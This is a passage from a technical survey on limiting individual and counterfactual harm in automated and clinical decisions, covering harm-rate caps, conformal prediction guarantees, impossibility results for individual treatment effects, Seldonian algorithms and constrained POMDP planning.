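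Vaskov and colleagues trained a rover to drive through a corridor with uncertain friction and a truck to park its trailer. On the rover, the best version of their constraint caused harm in 2% of runs, compared with 3–10% for the nine alternatives, some of which were their own. On the truck, a different version did best, causing harm in 11% of runs, compared with 14–23% for the others. The constraint that did worst on the truck only required the average violation to be no greater than the default's average, which again let good runs offset bad ones.

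The harm constraint worked better than the alternatives but didn't eliminate harm. It also needs a simulator that can repeat the same chance events under a different policy, since a hospital, for example, can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point.

### Caps for single decisions

Other researchers set a hard cap on the harm rate, though for one decision per person instead of a sequence. Wu, Jiang and Luo (2025), in *Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates*, consider treatments with a good or a bad outcome, such as survival or death. Let τ(x) be the average effect of treatment on people with features x, which is the share who benefit minus the share who are harmed. If the cap λ matters at all, the best rule is to treat when

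τ(x) > β* HR(x)

where β* is set so that the harm rate over the whole population is exactly λ. The decision-maker chooses the cap, and the penalty weight follows from it. In one of their examples, a drug benefits 80% of one group and harms the other 20%, while in a second group it benefits 60% and harms nobody. The average effect is 0.6 in both, but the first group gets the drug only if β* is below 3.

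Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026), in *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, extend the idea to several treatments and measure harm against the treatment each person has now. They rank groups by expected gain divided by the worst-case harm under an assumed range of correlations, then move groups to a better treatment in that order until they reach the cap. For instance, one switch might raise the success rate from 15% to 65%, a gain of 50 points, and another from 55% to 95%, a gain of 40 points. If a person's outcomes under the old and new treatments are independent, the first switch harms 5.25% of people and the second harms 2.75%, so the second has the higher ratio of gain to harm and comes first. They also reanalysed a breast cancer trial with 987 patients and showed that considering harm can change which combinations of treatment and patient group deserve lower priority.

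In the clinic, a cap of 5% gives the same policy as an average cost limit of 0.4. Everyone who tests negative gets the strong drug, and so does a randomly chosen 37.5% of those who test positive.

Half of the sensitive patients would be worse off under this policy, and their expected cost would be 4, four times the original ceiling. A cap on the harm rate still limits an average, though of a different quantity. If a type makes up no more than 5% of the population, the cap allows all of its members to be harmed, however severely.

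### Harmed compared with what?

The harm rate also depends on the default. If the clinic had always used the strong drug, switching everyone to the standard treatment would leave all 900 tolerant patients worse off, a harm rate of 90%. The suffering of sensitive patients on the strong drug would not count as harm. A cap on harm therefore favours whatever people are already getting.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of well-being instead of a default action. An action harms someone if it causes that person to fall below this level. They discuss a self-driving car that will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds, too soon for its driver, Bob, who needs 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into a fence and injures him. It did not harm him if the default is how he would have fared had the car done nothing, since he would have been injured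 much more. Bob claims that he could have swerved around the obstacle unhurt if the car had alerted him, and with that outcome as the default, the car did harm him. Beckers and colleagues consider it a strength of their definition that it turns disputes about harm into disputes about the right default, but someone still has to choose a default before an algorithm can use the definition.

*Quantifying Harm* (2022), by the same three researchers, measures harm as the shortfall from the default or from what the alternative would have given, whichever is lower. If the default is a customary tip worth 0.2 to a waiter, but the customer could give only 0.05 and gives 0.01, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04.

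With three or more treatments, pairwise comparisons can form a cycle. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) constructs an example with tuberculosis, in which the outcomes, from worst to best, are death, extensively drug-resistant infection, multidrug-resistant infection, latent infection, cure with side effects, and cure without side effects.

| Treatment | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die, 5/6 have a latent infection |
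| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 have an extensively drug-resistant infection, 1/2 are cured with side effects |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 have a multidrug-resistant infection, 1/6 are cured without side effects |

Whatever the correlation between a patient's potential outcomes, at least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two thirds do better on no treatment than on weak antibiotics. A hospital that adopted each improvement as its new default would switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, leaving most patients worse off than with no treatment.

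The circle arises because the comparison ignores the size of gains and losses. Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing expected utilities, which can't produce a circle, though the ranking then depends on how much worse one considers death than infection. Keeping the same default for all comparisons also avoids the circle, so the objection is strongest against a default that changes with every new treatment.

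### One step or the whole course

Li and colleagues compare immediate outcomes at each step, so a painful operation that brings years of benefit counts as harmful. In their simulation, too, treatment can worsen the present outcome while improving the patient's later state. Vaskov and colleagues instead compare everything that follows, because a vehicle's mistake may take several steps to cause a crash.

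A rate per step also does not determine how many people are harmed overall. If 10% of patients are harmed at each of ten steps, they could be the same 10% every time. If harm is independent across steps, about 65% of patients are harmed at least once.

### Is counterfactual harm the right target?

The deepest objection is that a decision-maker should not give special weight to counterfactual harm at all. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, contrast counterfactual harm with interventionist harm, which a treatment causes if people with the same known, relevant features do worse on average with it than without it. A randomised trial can measure this directly. In the clinic, patients who test positive average 7.5 on the strong drug and 6 on the standard treatment, so the strong drug does them no interventionist harm, although it leaves 31% of them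 worse off.

Sarvet and Stensrud point out that when the outcome is death, policies that put extra weight on counterfactual harm will generally let more people die. Scauda and colleagues take an example from earlier work that shows why. A drug lowers the death rate by 28 percentage points in both women and men. Among women it saves 28% and kills none, but among men it saves 49% and kills 21%. A strict cap on harm would withhold the drug from men. For every 100 men, this would avoid the 21 deaths the drug would have caused but allow the 49 it would have prevented.

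Supporters of the cap can reply that doctors are more responsible for deaths they cause than for deaths they fail to prevent. The dispute is then about the morality of acts and omissions, which statistics can't settle. But a hospital that adopts such a cap should say how many additional deaths it is willing to accept.

Sarvet and Stensrud also object that nobody can check whether a policy has met its target, because patients almost never learn what would have happened to them under the other treatment. By contrast, a hospital can compare a limit on average cost with the costs it records. In a reply to critics, *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), they argue that the two approaches lead to the same decisions in uncontroversial settings.

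Richens and colleagues have a good answer in cases where avoiding harm requires giving up little benefit. In one of their examples, Alice has made an investment whose return has a mean and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the return by up to 20, add a guaranteed $10, or cancel the investment and return her $80. Multiplying by 20 gives the highest mean, but it leaves her worse off than if the assistant had done nothing whenever the return is negative, which has a probability of 16%. Cancelling removes all risk but leaves her worse off 58% of the time, when the investment would have returned more than $80. Only adding $10 can never leave her worse off. Harm aversion is therefore different from both maximising the mean and avoiding risk. In a model of drug doses fitted to trial data, Richens and colleagues also found doses that were much less harmful without being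 less effective.

The preference for treatment 1 is also hard to dismiss, because just as many patients survive if it is chosen. But the preference depends on knowing that treatment 2 kills patients while treatment 1 fails to cure some of them. A trial that recorded only survival would show 80% for both. To tell the treatments apart, doctors would need to know the cause of each death or how the drugs work.

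## Whether data can certify a limit for one person

So far, the clinic's doctor has known that 10% of patients are sensitive and that the test is right 80% of the time. A real clinic has to estimate such numbers from other patients, so any promise it makes to one patient depends on how much it can infer about her outcome from theirs. Statisticians have worked out some limits on such inference, mostly for distribution-free methods, whose guarantees hold whatever distribution the data come from.

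### Marginal and conditional guarantees

A marginal guarantee holds on average over the population, while a conditional one holds given an individual's own features. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, illustrate the difference with a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug will lower her blood pressure, for example by 10–15 mmHg. If X stands for the patient's features, C(X) for the range the doctor gives, Y for the actual drop and α for the tolerated error rate, the two guarantees are:

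- marginal: P(Y is in C(X)) ≥ 1 − α
- conditional: P(Y is in C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for almost every x

With α = 0.05, the marginal guarantee allows the doctor to be wrong about every patient under 25 if they make up no more than 5% of patients and the doctor is right about everyone else. More generally, the error rate in a group that makes up a share p of patients can be as high as α/p, or 100% if that is lower. Similarly, an average limit of d allows a cost of up to d/p for a rare type that makes up a share p of the population.

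Marginal guarantees are easy to get. Split conformal prediction works as follows:

1. Use half of the data to fit any model that predicts Y from X.
2. For each of the m patients in the other half, compute the size of the model's error.
3. Sort these errors and take the one in position (1 − α)(m + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new patient, give a range that extends this far on either side of the model's prediction.

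With m = 99 and α = 0.05, step 3 picks the 95th smallest error. If the new patient comes from the same population, her error is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. This holds even if the model is bad. But every patient gets a range of the same width, so if young patients respond more variably than old ones, the ranges for young patients will be too narrow.

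### No exact guarantee for each set of features

Vovk (*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, 2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that distribution-free methods can't give a useful conditional guarantee when features are continuous. Any method that satisfies the guarantee for every distribution produces ranges with infinite expected length at almost every feature value x.

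Suppose people whose age and blood values almost exactly match one patient's respond to the drug in an extreme way. If they make up a share p of the population, a study of n people includes none of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to 1 when p is small enough. Its data then look the same as they would if these people responded like everyone else. A method guaranteed to be right in both cases has to allow for the extreme response in both, however extreme it is. Doctors avoid this problem by assuming that similar patients respond similarly. Under smoothness assumptions of this kind, statisticians can get conditional coverage in the limit as the data grow.

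Zaffran, Josse and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification with Missing Covariates*, work out what happens for groups that are rare but not infinitely small. Suppose a method guarantees coverage of 1 − α within a group that makes up a share p of the population, whatever the distribution. Then the range it gives to members of the group is infinite with probability at least

1 − α − p√(n + 1)

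With 10,000 people in the study, α = 0.05 and a group that makes up one in 1,000 people, the bound is about 85%. The study would include about ten members of the group, but split conformal prediction within the group needs at least 19 to produce a finite range at this level. For a group that makes up one in 100 people, the study would include about 100 members. The bound then drops below zero, so the theorem no longer rules out useful ranges.

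Zaffran and colleagues studied groups of patients with the same gaps in their records. Ten tests that may each be missing produce 1,024 possible patterns, and most of these will be rare. Zaffran and colleagues get useful ranges if gaps occur independently of the patients' features and also carry no further information about the outcome once the features are known, but neither assumption is enough alone.

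### Groups above a minimum size

A clinic might settle for limiting the error rate to α in every group that makes up at least a share δ of its patients. It can do this by tightening its marginal guarantee to an overall error rate of at most αδ. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the overall limit is 0.5%. Even if all the errors fall on the same tenth of patients, the error rate there is at most 5%.

Barber and colleagues prove that, with continuous features, distribution-free methods can do essentially no better than this, because outcomes that look random may depend on the features in a pattern too fine to detect from the data. The patients for whom the method fails would then form a group defined by the features, and the clinic has promised to protect every such group.

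How much this matters depends on the outcome. If errors follow a normal distribution, raising coverage from 95% to 99.5% widens the ranges by 43%, which may be tolerable. But to cap a rate of harm at 5% in every tenth of its patients, the clinic has to cut the overall rate to 0.5%, which could rule out most treatments.

The clinic can do better if it restricts the groups in advance, for example to age bands or to patients within some distance of one another. For each new patient, the method of Barber and colleagues computes a range from each listed group that includes her and has enough members in the data, then uses the widest. The ranges are useful if the groups' VC dimension, the largest number of points that the groups can divide in every possible way, is small compared with the amount of data. For groups of patients within some distance of a given point, the VC dimension is only one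 more than the number of features.

However, a list of groups based on features can't include a hidden type. Even an exact conditional guarantee would average over everyone with the same features, so a sensitive patient who tests negative would get the same guarantee as the tolerant patients with that result, who outnumber patients like her 36 to 1.

### How many people a treatment could harm

The harm rate is harder to certify than an ordinary error rate because nobody observes both of a person's potential outcomes. With a yes-or-no outcome, one can calculate the exact range of harm rates consistent with a trial's results.

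Let p₁ be the success rate with treatment and p₀ the success rate without it. Everyone belongs to one of four groups: people who succeed either way, people who succeed only with treatment, people who succeed only without it, and people who fail either way. The treatment harms those who succeed only without it. If a is the share who succeed either way, the harm rate is p₀ − a.

The trial doesn't reveal a, but a can't exceed p₀ or p₁. It also can't be less than p₁ + p₀ − 1, because the shares of people who succeed with and without treatment must overlap if they add up to more than 100%. Therefore

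max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ harm rate ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

If treatment raises the success rate from 50% to 60%, the harm rate may be anything from 0 to 40%. Both ends of this interval fit the same trial results:

| | Succeed either way | Succeed only with treatment | Succeed only without treatment | Fail either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least harm | 50% | 10% | 0% | 40% |
| Most harm | 10% | 50% | 40% | 0% |

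A larger trial would estimate p₀ and p₁ more precisely, but it would not narrow the interval between 0 and 40%. In the example of Richens and colleagues, survival data alone are consistent with a harm rate of up to 20% for either treatment, although the true rates are 0 and 10%.

Features can narrow the interval a lot. Kallus, in *What's the Harm?* (2022), derives sharp bounds, the tightest that the data can support without further assumptions. To compute them, one applies the formula to each group of people with the same features and then averages the results. Suppose treatment raises the success rate from 10% to 25% in half of the patients and from 90% to 95% in the other half. The overall rates are still 50% and 60%, but the harm rate can't exceed 10% in the first half or 5% in the second, so the upper bound falls from 40% to 7.5%. The interval narrows as the features predict each outcome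 more accurately.

### Predicting one person's treatment effect

For numerical outcomes, the natural goal is a range for the individual treatment effect, Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is a person's outcome with treatment and Y(0) is their outcome without it. Tao, Zhou and Yang (2026) prove in *Impossibility of Distribution-Free Predictive Inference for Individual Treatment Effects* that no distribution-free method can give a useful range under the usual assumptions of causal inference. These assumptions are that treatment is unrelated to the potential outcomes among people with the same features, and that everyone's chance of being treated is strictly between 0 and 1.

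The theorem concerns prediction sets, which may be ranges or other sets of numbers. If a set contains the new person's effect with probability at least 1 − α under every distribution that meets the assumptions, its expected length is infinite. With a continuous feature, it must also contain each fixed number with probability at least 1 − α. This is striking because the guarantee is only marginal, and marginal guarantees are easy to get for ordinary outcomes.

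The proof constructs a world in which everyone's effect is some absurd number, such as 1,000, and shows that the data can't rule it out:

1. **Fill in the missing outcomes.** Give each treated patient an untreated outcome 1,000 below the one observed, and each untreated patient a treated outcome 1,000 above it. Everyone's effect is now 1,000, and the observed data are unchanged.
2. **Hide the link between treatment and outcomes.** The new world may break the first assumption, because treated patients now have much lower untreated outcomes than the others. To repair this, cut a continuous feature into a huge number of cells and treat either everyone in a cell or nobody. The features then fully determine who gets treated, so the assumption holds. Nobody can detect the pattern unless two people fall into the same cell. With 1,000 patients, one new person and 50 million equally likely cells,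 the probability of that is about 1%, and more cells make it as small as one likes.
3. **Restore some chance of either treatment.** With a tiny probability, replace each person's treatment with the result of a coin toss. This hardly changes the data.

The prediction set must be valid in this world too, so it must contain 1,000 with probability at least 1 − α. Since the same argument works for every other number, the set's expected length is infinite.

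Tao and colleagues also prove that the expected length is infinite when there are no features. That result is less worrying because it depends on the possibility that nobody in the study gets the treatment, in which case the data would contain no information about the effect. Even if this almost never happens, the possibility makes the expected length infinite. The result for a continuous feature, however, also applies to typical studies.

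### Assumptions that make prediction possible

Tao and colleagues show that useful ranges are possible under stronger assumptions. In their example, a person's two potential outcomes are independent given her features, and the random part of each outcome has the same distribution for everyone. Their method estimates the average effect for people with given features, then pairs treated patients with untreated ones at random. It uses the difference between the two prediction errors in each pair to estimate how far individual effects vary around the average. If the estimated averages become accurate as the data grow, the coverage approaches 1 − α.

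No trial can show whether the two potential outcomes are independent. If they are normally distributed with equal variances and a correlation of −0.5, a range that assumes independence and is meant to cover 90% of effects covers only about 82%. In simulations with this correlation, the method of Tao and colleagues missed its coverage target.

Knowing the treatment probabilities, as in a randomised trial, also helps. It rules out the pattern of cells used in the proof, and Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't directly apply to methods that use this knowledge. In 2021, Lei and Candès proposed predicting a range for each potential outcome separately and subtracting one from the other. For example, if a patient's outcome is between 4 and 10 with treatment and between 2 and 8 without it, each with probability 95%, the effect is between −4 and 8 with probability at least 90%.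 The resulting range is valid, but it would often be too wide to show whether the treatment helps or harms.

Lei and Candès also suggested a shortcut that gives narrower ranges but, as they noted, has no formal guarantee. It learns from ranges for people in the study, for whom one of the two outcomes is known. Tao and colleagues give an example in which such a range covers 90% of effects in the study but only 75.5% for new people, because both outcomes are uncertain for new people. When the treatment probabilities were unknown and changed sharply between neighbouring patients, every method that Tao and colleagues tested fell well short of its target.

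### A guarantee for treatment decisions

A clinic may not need to predict anyone's effect if it only has to decide whom to treat. Jin and Egami take this approach in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*. For a yes-or-no outcome, they guarantee that

P(the policy treats the new person, and the treatment harms her) ≤ α

The method treats each decision as a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that the treatment would harm this person, and the policy treats her only if the p-value is at most α. In a randomised trial where half the people get the treatment, it works like this:

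1. On part of the data, estimate the success rate with and without treatment for people with given features. These give an estimated average benefit and, from the formula above, a worst-case harm rate.
2. Rank people by benefit divided by worst-case harm.
3. In the rest of the data, give each person a proxy label. Flag everyone who got the treatment and failed, and everyone who went without it and succeeded.
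4. Keep only some of these people for calibration. Where failure with treatment is estimated to be rarer than success without it, keep the treated people. Elsewhere keep the untreated ones.
5. For a new person, count the flagged people among those kept who rank at least as high as she does. The p-value is one plus this count, divided by one plus the number of people kept.
6. Treat her if the p-value is at most α and the estimated benefit is positive.

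With 999 people kept and α = 0.05, the policy treats her only if at most 49 flagged people rank as high as she does.

The flags make up for the missing outcomes. Anyone the treatment would harm fails with it and succeeds without it, so the method flags her whichever group the trial put her in. The method also flags many people the treatment would not harm, such as those who fail either way, which makes the policy more cautious. Step 4, which Jin and Egami call selective calibration, reduces unnecessary flags by using the group in which they are rarer.

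We can see why the bound holds by imagining that we know whom the treatment would harm. We list those people first, in order of rank, and everyone else after them. The new person is equally likely to be anywhere on the list, so she is in the first fraction α of it with probability at most α. If the treatment would harm her, her place depends only on how many other harmed people rank as high. The flags can only increase that count, and therefore the p-value. So the probability that the treatment would harm her and the policy still treats her is at most α.

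The guarantee holds for any sample size, and poor estimates in step 1 only reduce how many people benefit. Jin and Egami also handle trials with unequal treatment probabilities by weighting people differently. For data from outside trials, they must estimate those probabilities, and the guarantee then holds only as the sample grows, and only if either those estimates or the outcome estimates are right. In simulations where both were wrong, the harm rate could exceed the limit, but only moderately.

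### AI conversations about conspiracy theories

Jin and Egami applied the method to an experiment in which people named a conspiracy theory they believed and then talked to ChatGPT. The chatbot tried to talk the treatment group out of their theories and had neutral conversations with the control group. The outcome was whether a person's belief score was below 50 afterwards, as it was for 27.4% of the treatment group and 10.0% of the control group. A person counts as harmed if her score would have been below 50 after the neutral conversation but not after the persuasive one.

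Without using any features, these figures allow a harm rate between 0 and 10% if everyone gets the treatment. Jin and Egami set a cap of 2.5% and compared several policies on 667 participants whom they had held out:

| Policy | People treated | Estimated upper bound on harm rate | Estimated share with a score below 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 667 | 3.9% | 27.4% |
| Conformal policy, best average outcome | 605 | 2.5% | 25.4% |
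| Conformal policy, most people treated | 615 | 2.1% | 25.0% |
| Treat 2.5% at random | 16 | 0.1% | 10.4% |
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0% | 10.0% |

The conformal policies kept most of the benefit. The policy aimed at the best average outcome mainly treated people with firm beliefs. They had little to lose from treatment because they were unlikely to give up their beliefs after a neutral conversation.

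The harm figures are estimates of the worst case, since nobody knows whether any participant was harmed. The standard error is about 0.9 percentage points for the 2.5% figure and 1.1 for the 3.9% figure. These errors are too large for the experiment alone to show that the policy met the cap, or even that treating everyone would have broken it, so the reason to trust the cap is the theorem.

### Why the two results do not conflict

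Tao and colleagues show that useful guarantees about individual effects are impossible, while Jin and Egami provide a guarantee against individual harm. The two results are compatible because Jin and Egami make stronger assumptions and give a weaker guarantee. They know the treatment probabilities, which the impossibility theorem doesn't allow for. Their outcome is binary, so the effect can only be −1, 0 or 1, and no set of possible effects can be infinitely long. Their policy also doesn't have to specify each person's effect. It can withhold treatment when the effect is uncertain, and could meet any cap on harm by treating nobody.

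The promise is also marginal, so all the harm could fall on one hidden type, as with any cap on the harm rate. The cap doesn't limit the harm rate among the people treated either. A policy that treated only 16 of the 667 participants could harm all 16 and still meet the 2.5% cap.

Jin and Egami point out that a clinic can protect a visible group separately by calibrating only on its members. The p-value can't be lower than 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of members kept for calibration, so with a cap of 2.5%, the policy can't treat anyone in the group until the clinic has kept at least 39 members. A cap of 0.1% requires at least 999.

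### Safety tests on held-out data

The probability in Jin and Egami's guarantee averages over both the calibration data and new people, so an unlucky calibration sample could produce a policy that harms more people than the cap allows. Seldonian algorithms limit the probability of producing such a policy. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) is an early account of them, and Philip Thomas and colleagues published a later one in 2019. High-confidence RLHF, a method for training language models, builds on the same idea.

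The user states a limit and an acceptable probability of failure, δ. The algorithm then splits the data in two and proceeds as follows:

1. Use the first part to choose a candidate policy.
2. Use the second part to calculate an upper confidence bound on the policy's expected cost, which the true value exceeds with probability at most δ.
3. Return the policy if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise, report that no solution was found.

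The data used to certify a policy must be separate from the data used to choose it, because a policy chosen for doing little harm to some patients will usually look safer on those patients than it really is.

In the clinic, costs lie between 0 and 8, and giving everyone the strong drug costs 0.8 on average, against a limit of 1. Suppose the test patients' average cost is also 0.8 and δ is 5%. With Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution of costs in this range, the policy needs about 2,400 test patients to pass. With an approximation based on the normal distribution, it needs only about 390, but the 5% limit on the error probability then holds only approximately. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* calls algorithms that use such approximations quasi-Seldonian and favors them in practice, because strict Seldonian algorithms "tend to require too much data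 to be practical".

The test also usually rejects a policy that is exactly at the limit. The best type-wise policy in the clinic gives sensitive patients an expected cost of exactly 1, so it would fail a test of that limit at least 95% of the time. The learner has to aim for a lower cost and give up some reward to have a reasonable chance of passing.

### How many cases a rare harm requires

Serious harms usually need much lower limits than the ones in the clinic. Suppose a hospital wants to show with 95% confidence that a side effect occurs in fewer than one patient in 1,000. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, the probability of seeing no case among n patients would be 0.999ⁿ. That probability drops to 5% at n = 2,995, so the hospital needs about 3,000 patients in a row without the side effect. If it sees one case, it needs about 4,740 patients in total. For a limit of one in 10,000,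 it needs about 30,000 patients in a row without a case.

A treatment that meets the limit can easily fail this test. If the true rate is one in 2,000, half the limit, the probability of seeing no cases in 2,995 patients is only 22%. Even at one in 10,000, it is 74%.

The hospital would need many more patients to get the same assurance for each type of patient. For a type that makes up 1% of patients, it would need to treat about 300,000 people to include 3,000 of that type, and it would have to know which patients they were. If the type is hidden, the hospital can only report the overall rate, and a side effect that occurs in one patient in 2,000 overall could occur in one in 20 patients of that type.

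All this assumes that the hospital can recognise a harmful case. That is reasonable for a distinctive side effect, but not for counterfactual harm, where any treated patient who does badly might have done badly without the treatment. Proxy labels make the problem worse at low limits. To certify a harm rate below one in 1,000 for a treatment given to everyone, the worst-case bound must be below that rate, so in each group of similar patients, either almost everyone must do well with the treatment or almost everyone must do badly without it.

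### Measuring the same person more than once

Repeated measurements reveal something that a single measurement of each person can't, namely whether the same people bear most of the errors. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, use this to strengthen the marginal guarantee. Let α(x) be the probability that the range for a person with features x is wrong. The usual guarantee limits the average of α(x) to α. Lee and colleagues instead limit the average of its square:

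E[α(X)²] ≤ α²

If two measurements of a person are independent given her features, they both fall outside her range with probability α(x)². So the method uses the smaller of each person's two prediction errors and widens the ranges until both measurements fall outside in at most a fraction α² of cases.

With α = 0.05, the doctor could always be wrong about 5% of patients under the usual guarantee, but about only 0.25% under the new one. For a group that makes up a share p of patients, the highest possible error rate drops from α/p to α/√p, so for a group of 10% it drops from 50% to 16%. An exact guarantee for each person is still impossible if the features are continuous.

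The argument also extends to hidden types, because the method does not require knowing why one person's error rate is higher than another's. One can treat the type as a feature in the theorem without using it for prediction. The two measurements then only have to be independent given both the type and the visible features.

Lee and colleagues tested the method in a simulation with α = 0.2, where outcomes varied far more for some people than for others. Ordinary ranges of equal width were wrong 20% of the time on average, but the square of the error rate averaged 0.11, above the target of 0.04. The new method widened the ranges, which lowered that average to 0.04 and halved the average error rate to 10%. When the model also estimated how much each person's outcome varied, ordinary ranges came close to the target, and the stronger guarantee required almost no extra width.

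Measuring a person under both treatments could reveal even more. If a patient with a stable condition takes the strong drug one month and the standard one the next, and the effects of each wear off, the doctor can compare the two outcomes. This can't work if the outcome is death or a permanent cure. Trying both drugs also exposes the patient to the harm the doctor wants to avoid.

Even then, certifying a low risk for one person takes as much data as certifying it for a population. To show with 95% confidence that a drug harms a particular patient in fewer than one dose in 1,000, the doctor would need about 3,000 harmless doses, which would take over eight years at one a day. Her risk would also have to stay the same throughout. In the clinic, by contrast, a single harmless dose of the strong drug proves that a patient tolerates it, because the model assumes that sensitive patients always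 react.

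## What hidden state does to the guarantees

A hospital with unlimited data would know how common each type of patient is and how each type reacts to every drug, but it might still not know the next patient's type. Hidden state weakens the guarantee the hospital can give that patient, even with perfect estimates of everything else. It also makes good policies much harder to compute and to learn.

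### The same record, the same treatment

A policy chooses on the basis of a patient's record, so two patients with the same record face the same probability of each treatment. Suppose no observation distinguishes the types at all. If a patient gets a treatment with probability q, and it costs c(θ) for someone of type θ, a type-wise limit requires

q × c(θ) ≤ d for every type θ that fits the record

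The type with the highest cost sets the limit for everyone. In the clinic without its test, at most one patient in eight can have the strong drug, whatever her type. If one patient in a million had a type for which the drug had a cost of 800, the clinic could give it to only one patient in 800, although this rare type would add only 0.0008 to the average cost if everyone got the drug. This is a good reason to allow a higher ceiling for extremely rare types, but then somebody has to decide how much more harm those patients may bear.

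The better the observations distinguish tolerant patients from sensitive ones, the more they relax the restriction. If no record is more than R times as likely for a tolerant patient as for a sensitive one, a tolerant patient's chance of getting the strong drug is at most R times a sensitive patient's. A negative test has probability 0.8 for a tolerant patient and 0.2 for a sensitive one, so R is 4 with one test. Sensitive patients may get the drug with probability at most 1/8, so at most half of tolerant patients can get it. This maximum rises to 72.5% with two tests with independent errors, and to 96% with five.

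Repeating the test doesn't help if a lasting trait causes the errors. Suppose one sensitive patient in five has a body chemistry that always produces a negative result, and the other four always test positive. Each group then counts as a separate type. The first group's limit allows the strong drug after at most one negative test in eight, and the second group's limit allows it after at most one positive test in eight. This makes the test useless and lowers the mean reward from 7.85 to 6.5, even though the test is still right for 80% of sensitive patients.

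### The harm of finding out

The only better test may be the drug itself. Suppose a small trial dose always reveals the patient's type. It does nothing to tolerant patients but costs a sensitive one 3 units, compared with 8 for the full treatment. The doctor can give it after the ordinary test and before choosing a treatment. With a ceiling of 1, the best policies under the four limits change as follows:

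| Limit | Mean reward without trial dose | Mean reward with trial dose | Expected cost to a sensitive patient without trial dose | Expected cost to a sensitive patient with trial dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 10 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| History-wise | 8.96 | 9.68 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Type-wise | 7.85 | 9.00 | 1 | 1 |
| Run-wise | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Under the history-wise limit, everyone who tests positive gets the trial dose, because its expected harm is only (80/260) × 3 ≈ 0.92. The dose identifies the 180 tolerant patients, who go on to the strong drug, but it causes 3 units of harm to each of the 80 sensitive patients. A sensitive patient is therefore worse off on average than if the trial dose did not exist.

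The type-wise limit counts harm from learning a patient's type toward the same ceiling as any other harm to sensitive patients. It allows the trial dose for everyone who tests negative and for a randomly chosen one in six of those who test positive. The run-wise limit forbids the dose because its harm could reach 3. If the harm were never more than 1, the run-wise limit would allow the dose for everyone, and the mean reward would rise to 9.6, the same as with visible types. Under a run-wise limit, a small reduction in the dose's harm can therefore determine whether every patient's type can be learned or none can.

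### Planning with a known model

Treating beliefs as states turns a constrained POMDP into a CMDP with infinitely many states. The main planning methods differ in how they make this problem finite.

*Piecewise Linear Dynamic Programming for Constrained POMDPs* (Isom, Meyn and Braatz, 2008) introduced the first exact approach. For each candidate plan, the method records the expected value of the objective and the expected cost in each hidden state. The strong drug, for example, has costs of 8 and 0 for the two types. The plan's cost at a given belief is the average of these costs, weighted by the belief. The method builds longer plans from shorter ones and discards a plan if, at every belief where it meets the limit, some other plan also meets the limit and has a better expected value for the objective. Because another plan counts only at beliefs where it meets the limit, each comparison requires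 a mixed-integer programme, which is much harder to solve than a linear one.

Isom and colleagues define their problem with a cost limit that must hold for every starting state. If the starting state is the patient's type, this is a type-wise limit. But their algorithm checks the cost at the belief, which averages over the types. At a belief of 0.1, giving everyone the strong drug would pass the algorithm's check but fail the stated condition.

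Kim, Lee and colleagues, in *Point-Based Value Iteration for Constrained POMDPs*, raise two other objections. The algorithm enforces the limit at every intermediate stage, which an average limit doesn't require, and it considers only deterministic policies. They illustrate the second objection with a small example. An agent has one chance to take an action that costs 1 and earns 1, but at each step the opportunity has a 10% chance of vanishing without the agent noticing. The discount factor is 0.9 and the cost limit is 0.95. A deterministic agent can't act at once, since that would cost 1, so it waits one step and earns 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 on average. An agent that acts at once with probability 0.95, and otherwise never acts, earns 0.95 on average.

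Kim and colleagues also give an exact method for randomised policies, but they consider it only of theoretical interest. Their practical method plans for a sample of beliefs, each paired with a remaining cost budget. After each action, it divides the budget among the possible observations in proportion to their probability, so budget can't be moved from a reassuring observation to a worrying one. They concede that the average limit doesn't require this restriction, but without it the number of combinations becomes unmanageable. The restriction resembles the recursive constraints of Ho and colleagues, but it doesn't protect individuals in the same way. When the agent chooses randomly between two plans, it resets its budget to the expected cost of the chosen plan, which may be higher than the budget it had.

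In *Approximate Linear Programming for Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Poupart, Malhotra and colleagues adapt the linear programme for CMDPs by replacing states with beliefs. If only finitely many beliefs can arise, the programme gives the exact optimum. Otherwise, their method, CALP, keeps a finite set of beliefs and replaces any other belief with a probability distribution over members of the set. For instance, if the set contained only certainty that a patient is sensitive and certainty that she isn't, a 31% belief that she is sensitive would become a 31% chance of knowing that she is and a 69% chance of knowing that she isn't.

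The programme thus assumes information that the planner won't have, so it overestimates the achievable reward. Poupart and colleagues prove that its answer is an upper bound on the true optimum. They can also calculate the resulting policy's actual reward and cost, and they add beliefs until the estimated and actual rewards are close. Importantly for safety, they prove that the policy's actual expected cost can exceed the limit set in the programme. They correct for this by lowering that limit until the actual cost falls to the real limit.

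### Solving a series of ordinary problems

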